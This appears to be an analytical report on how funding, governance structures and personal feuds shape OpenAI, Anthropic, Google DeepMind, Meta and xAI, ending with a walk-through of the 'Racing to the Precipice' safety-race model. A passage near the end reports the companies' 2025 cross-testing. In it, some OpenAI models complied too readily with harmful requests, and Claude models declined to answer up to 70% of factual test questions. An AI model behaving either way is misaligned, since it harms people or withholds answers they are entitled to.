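Anthropic is a long way from running out of money. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Share sales in November added about $117 billion, bringing the total to well over three years of payments at the coming year's rate. Most of its $104 billion net loss for the first nine months is an accounting charge that arose because the company's own value went up. Anthropic could afford a delay of some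 months. Several years without growth would be a more serious problem, because investors bought shares at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment, offers it loans to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. Suppliers gain when Anthropic buys more computers, even if a slower pace would be wiser. Zinner found no sign that any of these suppliers had used its contracts to pressure Anthropic.

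### What Microsoft bought from OpenAI

OpenAI first tried to solve the problem of investors by creating a capped-profit company in 2019. Investors could earn up to a fixed sum, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The court order gives Microsoft's terms.

| Date | Microsoft invested | Most it could take out | Multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
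| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

The maximum multiple investors could earn fell as OpenAI became less risky. Few investments return twenty times their cost, or even six, so the caps would matter only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale, as the founders intended. If AGI produced a fortune unlike any before it, they wanted most of it to go to the public.

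The last cap was much looser than it looks because it started at $60 billion and grew by 20% a year, doubling roughly every four years. At that rate, it would eventually outgrow any business that grew more slowly. If the first increase came in January 2025, the cap rose to $72 billion that year and $86.4 billion in 2026, and it would have reached $103.7 billion in January 2027. By January 2031, Microsoft could have taken out $215 billion, more than 21 times its money.

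OpenAI set the cap on its investors' combined returns "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would share in the returns only after investors had received that amount. Yet the draft announcement that Altman sent Musk in March 2019 said investors understood "that they should never expect a profit". The statements are compatible, because the announcement warned investors about risk, while the cap limited what they could receive if the company succeeded. But someone who read only the warning would hardly have guessed that the cap was so high.

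Microsoft's money also came with conditions. Under the 2019 agreement, Microsoft became the only cloud supplier to both OpenAI's company and its nonprofit. It also got the exclusive right to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not release that model openly. The founders had already expected to become less open for safety reasons, but here they gave up some openness in exchange for computers. Notes from an October 2020 meeting of Microsoft executives include the phrase "we are effectively owning", which the judge presumed referred to OpenAI.

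In February 2022, Altman sent Microsoft plans for another restructuring. One aim was to remove the nonprofit from formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk". The risk was legal, since an American charity may not be run for private gain and OpenAI's business had begun to look like that. OpenAI's leaders were therefore thinking of ending the nonprofit's control nine months before ChatGPT came out, when they had neither a hit product nor a valuation in the hundreds of billions.

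### What the nonprofit kept in 2025

Later investors made restructuring a condition. In 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but could cut the sum to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI had intended to end the nonprofit's control altogether, but it dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states.

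On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. It received about 26% of the shares and a warrant for more if the company's value rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Microsoft received about 27%, then worth about $135 billion. By the arithmetic above, Microsoft's three caps came to about $104 billion that year, so OpenAI removed them at roughly the time they might have begun to limit Microsoft's returns.

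Whether the nonprofit got a good price depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the company eventually pays out $1 trillion. Under the old terms, with an overall cap of $250 billion for investors, the nonprofit would have received the other $750 billion, but 26% of the shares gives it only $260 billion. If the company pays out less than about $338 billion, the new terms are better for the nonprofit, because under the old ones it got nothing until investors had their full $250 billion. Later investments probably raised the cap, and the break-even point rises with it, staying at about 1.35 times the cap. The nonprofit therefore exchanged most of an extreme windfall, which the caps were meant to capture, for a surer share of more ordinary profits, although the warrant gives back some of the windfall.

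The attorneys general were more concerned with control. Delaware's attorney general said she would not object to the change as long as OpenAI met several conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can order the company to reduce a danger and can stop the release of a model. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a member of the board. The nonprofit also had a year to find at least two directors who don't serve on the company's board, because the two boards were almost identical. California's attorney general agreed to similar terms with OpenAI.

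On paper, this is a stronger safeguard than most companies have, but it depends on people being willing to use it. OpenAI's nonprofit also had the power to dismiss Altman in 2023.

### How Anthropic raised money without giving up votes

Anthropic's founders had watched OpenAI's difficulties from the inside, and they designed their company's voting rules with investors in mind. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, but the founders decide those seats because their special share carries 50.1% of the vote.

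Outside investors have very little say at Anthropic. The company told buyers of its ordinary shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amazon and Google each own more than 13% of the company but have no general vote. Anthropic also warned in its draft prospectus, which Reuters saw, that its decisions might conflict with its "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests" (Ya Libnan, 2026, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*).

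The public offering still raised $93.5 billion, and seven chip and cloud companies paid another $26 billion for non-voting shares at the same price as other investors, according to Anthropic (2026). This is good evidence that a company can raise large sums without handing over control. SoftBank could insist on a new structure at OpenAI, but investors who badly want to own part of a company will accept weak rights, though they still expect it to grow.

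The trust is a weaker check on the founders than on investors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that it has no authority over strategy or daily management. Its designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large majority of shareholders could change it, and that the required majority would grow over time. The agreement that sets out how shareholders can change the trust is not public, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

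The trustees choose their own successors, but they must first notify a committee of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei on that committee, using an exemption from the stock exchange's usual rules on independence. It would be a mistake to count on the trust to stop the founders if they tried to override it in a dispute over safety, though none of this shows that they would.

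The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, so a founder who keeps the pledge would be left with around $4 billion. The seven pledges together were worth $112 billion at that price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). If the founders follow through, the gifts will be hard to reconcile with the theory that they acted only for personal wealth, although they would still be very rich.

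The pledge doesn't address the founders' power. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of his shares and still have a say in the controlling vote. That vote has some limits. If most of the founders can't agree, the special share follows the public shareholders' vote, and it disappears once fewer than three founders have been members of the holding company for 90 days.

### Developers with a parent to pay the bills

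Since Google bought it, DeepMind has not had to sell shares to build a model, so it has had no outside investors to satisfy. Its parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. In exchange for this security, DeepMind gave up its independence. Its founders asked Google for more legal autonomy for years, but the talks failed in 2021. In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Google, which had a search business to defend, merged the laboratory with its other main AI group and gave it a much larger part in making products.

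Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, but even that may not be enough to pay for its expansion in AI. In October 2026, KSL carried a report that Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale to fund the expansion.

Meta also shows that a founder who can ignore shareholders is not always more careful than they are. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. Some shareholders had tried to raise those concerns and wanted more caution, but the company resisted them for years, and the founder had the votes to refuse.

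Musk pays for xAI partly with the earnings and borrowing power of SpaceX, whose share offering in June 2026 raised $85.7 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Musk could slow xAI down at any time, and no shareholder could stop him. He has also let a competitor use his Colossus data center. DW's *Why Anthropic has the edge over OpenAI in IPO race* (2026) reports that Anthropic had turned to it when short of computing power.

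All five companies are spending enormous sums on computing, whether the money comes from investors, a parent company's profits or another of the owner's businesses. Competition explains the spending better than pressure from outside investors does, because Google and Meta are spending heavily too, without relying on such investors for the money. Dependence on investors probably has more effect on how a company tries to earn the money back.

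### How money reaches particular decisions

Employees who own shares can have more influence than the board. When OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023, staff were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and his removal put the sale in doubt. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Altman quickly returned after what Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, calls "an unprecedented employee revolt" and heavy pressure from investors, though neither employees nor investors had a formal say. Many employees may have signed out of loyalty, or because the board explained its decision so badly, and the letter doesn't show how many were thinking of the sale.

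The risk of losing shares can also keep people quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

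Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he had not known about the clause and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to take back those shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. Executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so Altman may have been telling the truth. Either way, the clause meant the best-informed critics could lose money by speaking, and outsiders judging OpenAI's conduct before 2024 heard less from them than they should have.

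Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that it had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

Altman called advertising a "last resort" in 2024. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for US users on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. It promised that advertisers would not influence the answers or see users' conversations. By June ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, most of whom paid nothing. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told DW that making money from so many free users was "a fundamentally different and more difficult problem" than selling to companies.

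OpenAI says that advertising lets more people use its tools without paying. That is true, and it fits the founders' promise to spread the benefits of AI. A company with huge computing bills and few paying users would also do this whatever its ideals. Advertising creates a risky incentive, because the company earns more when people keep talking to its chatbot, even if a short answer would have served them better.

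Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep its chatbot free of advertising. That promise cost it far less than it would have cost OpenAI, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and earns most of its revenue by charging for the amount of data its models process.

An upcoming share offering gives executives another reason to worry about growth. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second, and lower prices and discounts cost the company about $600 million. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares but has already lowered the valuation it was seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to list at a reasonable price, one observer quoted by Fortune (2026) wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general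 to change their 2025 agreement. As of early December, there were no reports that it had asked.

Anthropic departed from this pattern before its listing when it took a $2 billion charge in the third quarter for matching its employees' gifts to charity. Without the charge, it would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the last results investors saw before they bought. The charge involved no cash, and professional investors would have allowed for it, but a company that cared only about its figures would have waited a few months to take it.

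### Could anyone else have paid?

Altman's defense is that only commercial money could pay for OpenAI's mission. AI companies often extend this argument to safety, saying that someone has to study the most capable models and that only a company that sells them can afford to build them.

The first half of the argument holds up fairly well. Musk, who later sued over the change, told his co-founders in 2018 that several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough. Karan Girotra, a professor at Cornell Tech, told Hürriyet Daily News that people can build big things with nonprofit money alone, but that AI was also a risky investment in OpenAI's early years. A government could have paid, as the American government did for the Moon landings, and in 2017 Brockman imagined OpenAI ending up as a government project. But no government was offering to pay when OpenAI went looking for money.

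The part about safety is weaker. Some safety research needs the most capable models, since nobody can test how a system behaves before it exists, but researchers can do it with access to a model they don't own or sell. Outside testers such as METR already examine companies' models this way. They still depend on somebody having built the model, so the argument rests on the premise in Altman's first email to Musk, that AI is coming whoever builds it. People who accept that premise have a reason to want careful companies at the frontier, while people who think governments could slow everyone down will see the same companies as part of the problem.

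A company that needs commercial investment still has choices about the terms. Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI while its caps on investors' returns were in force, and Anthropic's suppliers paid $26 billion for non-voting shares. The need for capital therefore can't by itself justify removing the caps or the size of the founders' stakes. However, OpenAI might not have been able to raise the far larger sums of 2025 on the old terms.

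It is also hard to check how much of the money pays for safety. Computing and infrastructure are Anthropic's largest reported expense, but the same computers train new models, serve customers and run safety experiments. The total would look the same to an investor whether a company used 2% of that computing for safety or 20%.

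## Has personal rivalry changed what companies release, and when?

OpenAI released ChatGPT for free on 30 November 2022, so the need for revenue explains little about the timing. According to a June 2026 Reuters report republished by Daily Sabah, fear of a company run by former colleagues was a bigger factor.

### The two weeks before ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 but kept it from the public while it did safety research. At OpenAI, some employees were building a "super-assistant", and the co-founder John Schulman was separately working on a chat interface. OpenAI officials at one point considered launching an assistant in March 2023, alongside the company's next large model, GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumors of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. One person remembered the instruction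 as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, so the rush got a chatbot to the public about three and a half months earlier than the March plan would have. But OpenAI had only considered that plan and might have changed it anyway. Reuters learned of both the plan and Altman's order from four people it did not name. Both companies declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives.

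When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it said it wanted feedback from users to learn about the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in February 2023 that some at OpenAI worried rivals would release chatbots before GPT-4 was ready, and also thought feedback on an older model would help them improve GPT-4. The wish for feedback was probably sincere, but it doesn't explain the two-week deadline for the launch.

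OpenAI's rush to release ChatGPT brought forward the release more than it sped up the technology, since the company had finished training the underlying model in early 2022. Still, ChatGPT drew millions of users and upset other companies' plans, so its early release led them to move earlier too.

It is harder to say whether any of this was personal. Nobody has reported a similar scramble at OpenAI when Google showed off a chatbot in 2021, or when Meta opened one to the American public in August 2022. Personal rivalry could explain why Anthropic alarmed Altman more, but so could the competitive threat. Google was keeping its best chatbot mostly to itself, Meta's was poor, and Anthropic's founders had built GPT-3. Altman knew how good they were, so he had reason to worry about them even if he had liked them.

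### Why the Amodeis left OpenAI

In a 2024 interview quoted in the Miami Herald's *Battle of the AI brands*, Dario Amodei said he left OpenAI because he had a different vision of how to handle AI safety and it was "incredibly unproductive" to argue with someone else's. Keach Hagey's account of the departure for The Wall Street Journal, which To Vima republished in March 2026, is longer and less dignified.

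One quarrel was plainly about principle. In the fall of 2017, an adviser Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could coordinate between AI companies and governments. Hagey reports that Brockman saw the idea as a way to raise money, by selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China was close to treason, and he considered quitting.

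Roose heard a similar story while interviewing more than 150 people for his 2026 book *The AGI Chronicles*. Five described a plan to auction rights to the technology among governments. Brockman and Sutskever reasoned that governments would eventually seize AGI anyway, so OpenAI might as well sell it and use the money. In an email that December, Amodei warned colleagues that the plan would worsen an arms race and could lead to human rights abuses, according to *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, 龙's summary of Roose's article in The Atlantic.

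OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. The New Yorker reviewed documents from the time and concluded that the plan was real, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. Some of the plan's harshest critics now work for a competitor, but the documents and Amodei's email make it unlikely that they invented the dispute later.

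According to Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a report by The Information, Amodei's worries about safety also delayed Microsoft's first $1 billion investment in OpenAI by several months, because his team feared that GPT-3, which was not yet in training, might reach AGI. GPT-3 fell far short of that, but a manager who was only after status would hardly have delayed the company's largest investment over such a fear.

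Other quarrels were about status and credit. When Musk left in 2018, Dario Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He soon learned that Altman had told the two men that they could fire him if he did badly. Later Brockman wanted to work on the language models that became the GPT series, and both Amodeis refused to work with him. Dario was angry to find out that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. When Altman promoted him in 2019, the terms included publicity equal to that of Brockman and Sutskever, and a promise not to disparage projects he didn't believe in.

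By early 2020 Altman was accusing the Amodei siblings of encouraging colleagues to send the board bad reports about him, which they denied. When Altman visited Dario late that year to ask him to stay, Dario said he would have to report directly to the board and couldn't work with Brockman. Neither condition was a safety rule, but Dario had come to think of Altman as a manipulator and would have had little use for his promises about safety.

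The two kinds of grievance were also mixed in the negotiations with Microsoft. Amodei wanted to protect OpenAI's promise to assist a safer project instead of racing it. The most likely way to keep that promise was for the other project to buy OpenAI, so he insisted that Microsoft have no veto over a sale. Altman told him that Microsoft would not agree, but Amodei doubted that this was the full explanation. He had begun keeping a record of times when he thought Altman had misled him.

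In December 2020, seven people announced at an all-staff video meeting that they were leaving OpenAI. The company removed them from the call and locked their laptops. According to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), the group had called the exit talks "The Divorce", and the two sides discussed how many employees the group could take, how long each side would refrain from poaching, and whether they could criticise each other in public. In a parting memo, Amodei wrote that the ideal AI company would be 75% devoted to the public good and 25% to the market.

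According to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, Hagey found plenty of evidence for the safety explanation, but slights and power struggles also mattered. That seems right. Amodei might have stayed at OpenAI and argued for caution there if Altman and Brockman had been easier to work with. But his fight over Microsoft's veto suggests that he cared about more than rank.

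Whatever its causes, the split turned one group of researchers into two competing companies. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames it for something like a race to build ever more powerful models. The rush to release ChatGPT fits that view, because without the split there would have been no rumors about Anthropic that November. Feuds may have affected the pace of AI mostly by creating new companies, which then competed in the ordinary way.

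### Products, advertisements and a race to list shares

After OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023, they talked to Amodei about merging OpenAI and Anthropic under his leadership. A former OpenAI executive testified that the board considered the idea "extremely briefly", and according to press reports at the time, Amodei declined. News of the talks infuriated many OpenAI employees, and Reuters reported that their anger lasted after Altman returned.

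Since then, each company has copied what worked for the other. In late 2024 Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, after seeing OpenAI succeed with them. A year later a powerful update to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, prompted OpenAI to put more staff and money into its own, Codex. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told Reuters that people now bet on OpenAI following every Anthropic release, "and vice versa".

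Commercial competition is enough to explain all of this, without the dislike between the two men. Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek all released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's, and any software company losing customers to a rival's coding tool would want one of its own.

Rival companies' release dates can be suspiciously close. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex less than an hour later. A model takes far longer than an hour to build, so rivalry could at most have determined the day of release. It matters much more whether OpenAI cut any testing to release that day, and we can't tell that from the timing alone.

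That same week the companies fought over advertisements. Anthropic spent millions of dollars on commercials with titles such as "Betrayal" and the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Two of them ran during the Super Bowl. One commercial showed an AI trainer interrupting a workout plan to sell insoles that make the wearer taller, the sort of advertising OpenAI had promised not to allow. Altman called the commercials funny but "clearly dishonest". He also called Anthropic "authoritarian" and said it sold an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI wanted to reach billions who couldn't pay, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026).

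Daniela Amodei said on television that Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign was not about OpenAI or any other company (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*). That is hard to believe because, by Hagey's account, Anthropic had a brand strategy that cast it as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and Dario Amodei had likened OpenAI and others to tobacco companies in messages to colleagues. In the same messages, he compared Altman's court battle with Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin.

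The commercials were still fairly ordinary marketing. Coke and Pepsi have mocked each other for decades without a personal falling-out, and Anthropic's promise of an ad-free chatbot was a real difference it could advertise. Altman's response is more likely to be a decision that a calmer competitor would not have made. The marketing professor Scott Galloway argued that market leaders don't acknowledge the competition, according to eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*. If Galloway is right, Altman gave a smaller rival free publicity because it had annoyed him. But OpenAI kept its plan to sell advertisements, so the quarrel changed what people said about the product more than it changed the product.

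Later that month, at a summit in India, Altman and Amodei were the only leaders on stage who wouldn't join hands.

The contest to list shares first involved far more money. OpenAI had told some investors that it might go public as early as September 2026, and many advisers expected it to take the first step. Anthropic announced a confidential filing on 1 June, and OpenAI followed a week later. Executives at each company pressed their bankers for news of the other's plans, and some banks put up internal barriers to prevent leaks.

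Anthropic and OpenAI had a good commercial reason to want to go public first. They count revenue differently, and whichever went first could get investors used to its own method, as the analyst Gil Luria pointed out. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through Amazon's cloud and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of costs. OpenAI, in its sales through Microsoft, records only what remains after Microsoft's share. Profit is the same either way, but Anthropic's method makes it look bigger. OpenAI's chief revenue officer told staff in April that the company considered Anthropic's figures inflated. Anthropic replied that it follows established practice, because it is the main seller and its cloud partners are distributors.

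Altman clashed with his finance chief, Sarah Friar, over whether OpenAI could meet the requirements for a listing so quickly, three people told Reuters. He reportedly told her to figure it out or hire bankers and lawyers who could. Friar later told advisers that the leadership agreed on timing, and Altman said on CNBC that he didn't want to rush.

Anthropic went public before OpenAI, in a November offering that set a record (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Its shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Whatever Altman wanted in the spring, he didn't push OpenAI into a hurried listing to beat Amodei.

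### Musk's changing opponents

Musk's fear of Google began with its co-founder Larry Page, who had been a close friend. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark, whose institute Musk has funded, described an argument at a party in which Page defended a future of digital minds and accused Musk of being "specieist" for favoring humans. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, Musk tried to arrange to buy DeepMind before Google could, and told Hassabis that Page shouldn't control the future of AI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and by 2016 Musk was writing to Brockman about the stress it caused him.

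Musk had treated Hassabis as someone to rescue from Page, but two years later he feared that Hassabis himself would rule the world. After ChatGPT's success, Musk came to see Altman as the main danger. He has tended to fear whoever was ahead, which suggests that his alarm was never only a grudge against one man. This pattern is consistent with both a sincere fear of concentrated power and a desire to be in front.

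Musk's first steps with xAI are just as ambiguous. He registered the company in Nevada in March 2023 and, about two weeks later, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. Only OpenAI was known to have a model at that level, so a pause would have given a new competitor time to catch up, but Musk had also been warning about AI for nearly a decade.

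Musk's feud with OpenAI probably did affect what xAI released. He complained that ChatGPT's makers were training it to be politically correct, and when xAI introduced its chatbot, Grok, that November, it advertised that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other systems refused. This also filled a gap in the market, which was a sensible choice for a latecomer. Musk's next decision, to publish the weights of Grok-1 (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to use, is harder to explain without the feud. xAI released them less than three weeks after he filed his first lawsuit against OpenAI, on 29 February 2024, accusing it of abandoning openness. He later withdrew the suit.

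xAI seems to have released Grok-1 partly to win an argument, since a company suing another for secrecy would look foolish if it kept its own model secret. But Grok-1 was already well behind the best models, so xAI gave up little by releasing it. Meta was also publishing its models' weights, though it hadn't sued anyone.

In February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Altman turned the offer down, jokingly offering to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion, and the board unanimously rejected it. OpenAI later argued in court that the bid was a sham. The offer could hurt OpenAI even if it failed, because the company was then planning to buy out its nonprofit's control, and a rival offer made a low price harder to defend. Musk said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI stayed a charity. He could have made the same offer to protect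 the charity, to handicap a competitor or to humiliate Altman.

Elon Musk could afford to keep competing. When he merged xAI with his social network X in March 2025, he valued xAI at $80 billion, while private investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion, The Information reported. Anthropic was taking in about $120 million a month, probably much more than xAI.

### Does each leader distrust all the others?

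Roose's book has encouraged the idea that mutual distrust drives the AI race. KLCC's *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026) presents the feuds in its headline as driving the race. In a stronger version of the claim, each leader believes the others can't be trusted with powerful AI and so feels obliged to build it first.

The evidence of personal rivalry is strongest for Amodei. He has long worried that Altman and OpenAI would end up controlling the most powerful systems, according to Z Finance, and some people at Anthropic joked that he had a syndrome named after Altman. People who know both men told Roose that they still despise each other. Musk's fear of Hassabis, and later of Altman, is also well documented.

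The claim fits two of the leaders well, but there is much less evidence for the others, and applying it to them is mostly guesswork. In VandeHei's summary of the book, colleagues complain that Altman tells different people different things, and his reason for pursuing size remains a mystery. He may have called Anthropic "authoritarian" because he fears who will control AI, or just because some commercials irritated him. Hassabis appears as a scientist who doubted that bigger models were the way forward and then had to chase Altman and Amodei, who had bet on them. That gives him a reason to resent them, but it isn't evidence that he thinks either is dangerous.

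### The same behavior without a feud

Meta recruited aggressively in 2025, though its campaign had much less personal history behind it. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed developers that spring. In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. Altman said that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people had received such offers. Enough researchers left OpenAI that its research chief, Mark Chen, wrote to staff that it felt as if someone had broken into their home.

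Zuckerberg had fallen behind and had money, which was enough for him to try to recruit OpenAI's staff more aggressively than Amodei has since leaving the company. Unlike Amodei, Zuckerberg had no old partnership with Altman to avenge.

OpenAI's response to Google is also evidence against the theory that personal feuds drive release decisions. The Information reported that on 1 December 2025 Altman declared a "code red", ordering the company to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. The main threat was Google, whose new Gemini 3 model had done very well, and OpenAI delayed work on advertising and several other products. Google had also declared a code red after ChatGPT came out. Altman and Hassabis have never had a falling-out like the one between Altman and Amodei, yet competition between their companies has changed priorities at least as much.

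Anthropic gave up some sales in June 2025 when it cut most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power. Many companies would refuse to supply a direct competitor, though, and losing sales is less of a sacrifice when computing power is short. Few of the decisions that outsiders can examine are both expensive and hard to explain without a personal grudge. Musk's lawsuit is probably the best example, given his reported message that its targets would become the most hated men in America. But it concerned control of a company rather than the release of a model.

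### Cooperation between people who dislike each other

These companies usually accept profitable or useful deals with each other, which they would not do if hatred governed them. Anthropic rents computing power from Musk, for example, though Amodei has been openly wary of him. The deal brings Musk income, and he may not mind that it helps Altman's strongest competitor.

Political alliances tend to follow business interests. In July 2026 OpenAI joined Google, Microsoft and Meta in signing a letter supporting AI models with published weights, a year after Meta poached OpenAI staff, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic, which doesn't publish its models' weights, called for mandatory safety tests. Within the same week, more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories signed a joint petition to Washington, *Pacing the Frontier*, despite their employers'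 quarrels.

Musk asked Zuckerberg, whom he had once challenged to a cage fight, about helping to finance the 2025 bid for OpenAI, according to a court filing that August. Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta joined the bid.

Despite their bitter history, OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's models in the summer of 2025, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as its own models or better overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied too readily with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted. On questions meant to catch models inventing facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

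OpenAI and Anthropic had therefore each published some findings that were flattering to the other company and awkward for their own. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of use, but said access for safety testing would continue. The exchange took some staff time and was slightly embarrassing for both companies, but neither had to hold back a product, because every model they tested was already available to the public.

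## Why might rivalry reduce safety even among well-meaning companies?

Distrust between AI companies can affect how carefully they build a model as well as when they release it. Even leaders who wanted no money might cut some safety work if they thought losing to a rival would be worse. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman expressed this argument mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), two years before OpenAI existed, and economists who model AI races still cite the paper.

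### A race without money

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random from 0 to m, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

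In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, so all n teams choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues thought this uncertainty was close to AI researchers' real situation, since researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, d. Its chance of winning rises by d/m, which is the chance that its best rival was ahead by less than d. Its own win is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so it gains se by winning instead of losing. The expected gain from the cut is d × se/m. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it d/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, so se/m = 1/n, and therefore

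s = m/(ne)

with a maximum of 1. This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues reach, and the chance of disaster is 1 − s.

Suppose two teams with m = 1 and e = 1 both start from complete safety. If one cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. The better odds add 0.01 to its expected payoff, while the added risk of disaster takes away 0.005, so it makes the cut. Its rival does the same for the same reason. Both keep cutting until s = 0.5, where the gain and loss from another cut are equal. Each team still has a 50% chance of winning, as it would have with full precautions, but the chance of disaster is now 50%.

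If e falls to 0.6, the chance of disaster drops to about 17%, and at e = 0.5 it is zero. With four teams and e = 0.5, the chance is back at 50%. Skill matters too. If m were 2, even two teams with e = 1 would choose complete safety, because cutting corners would add little to their chances of winning.

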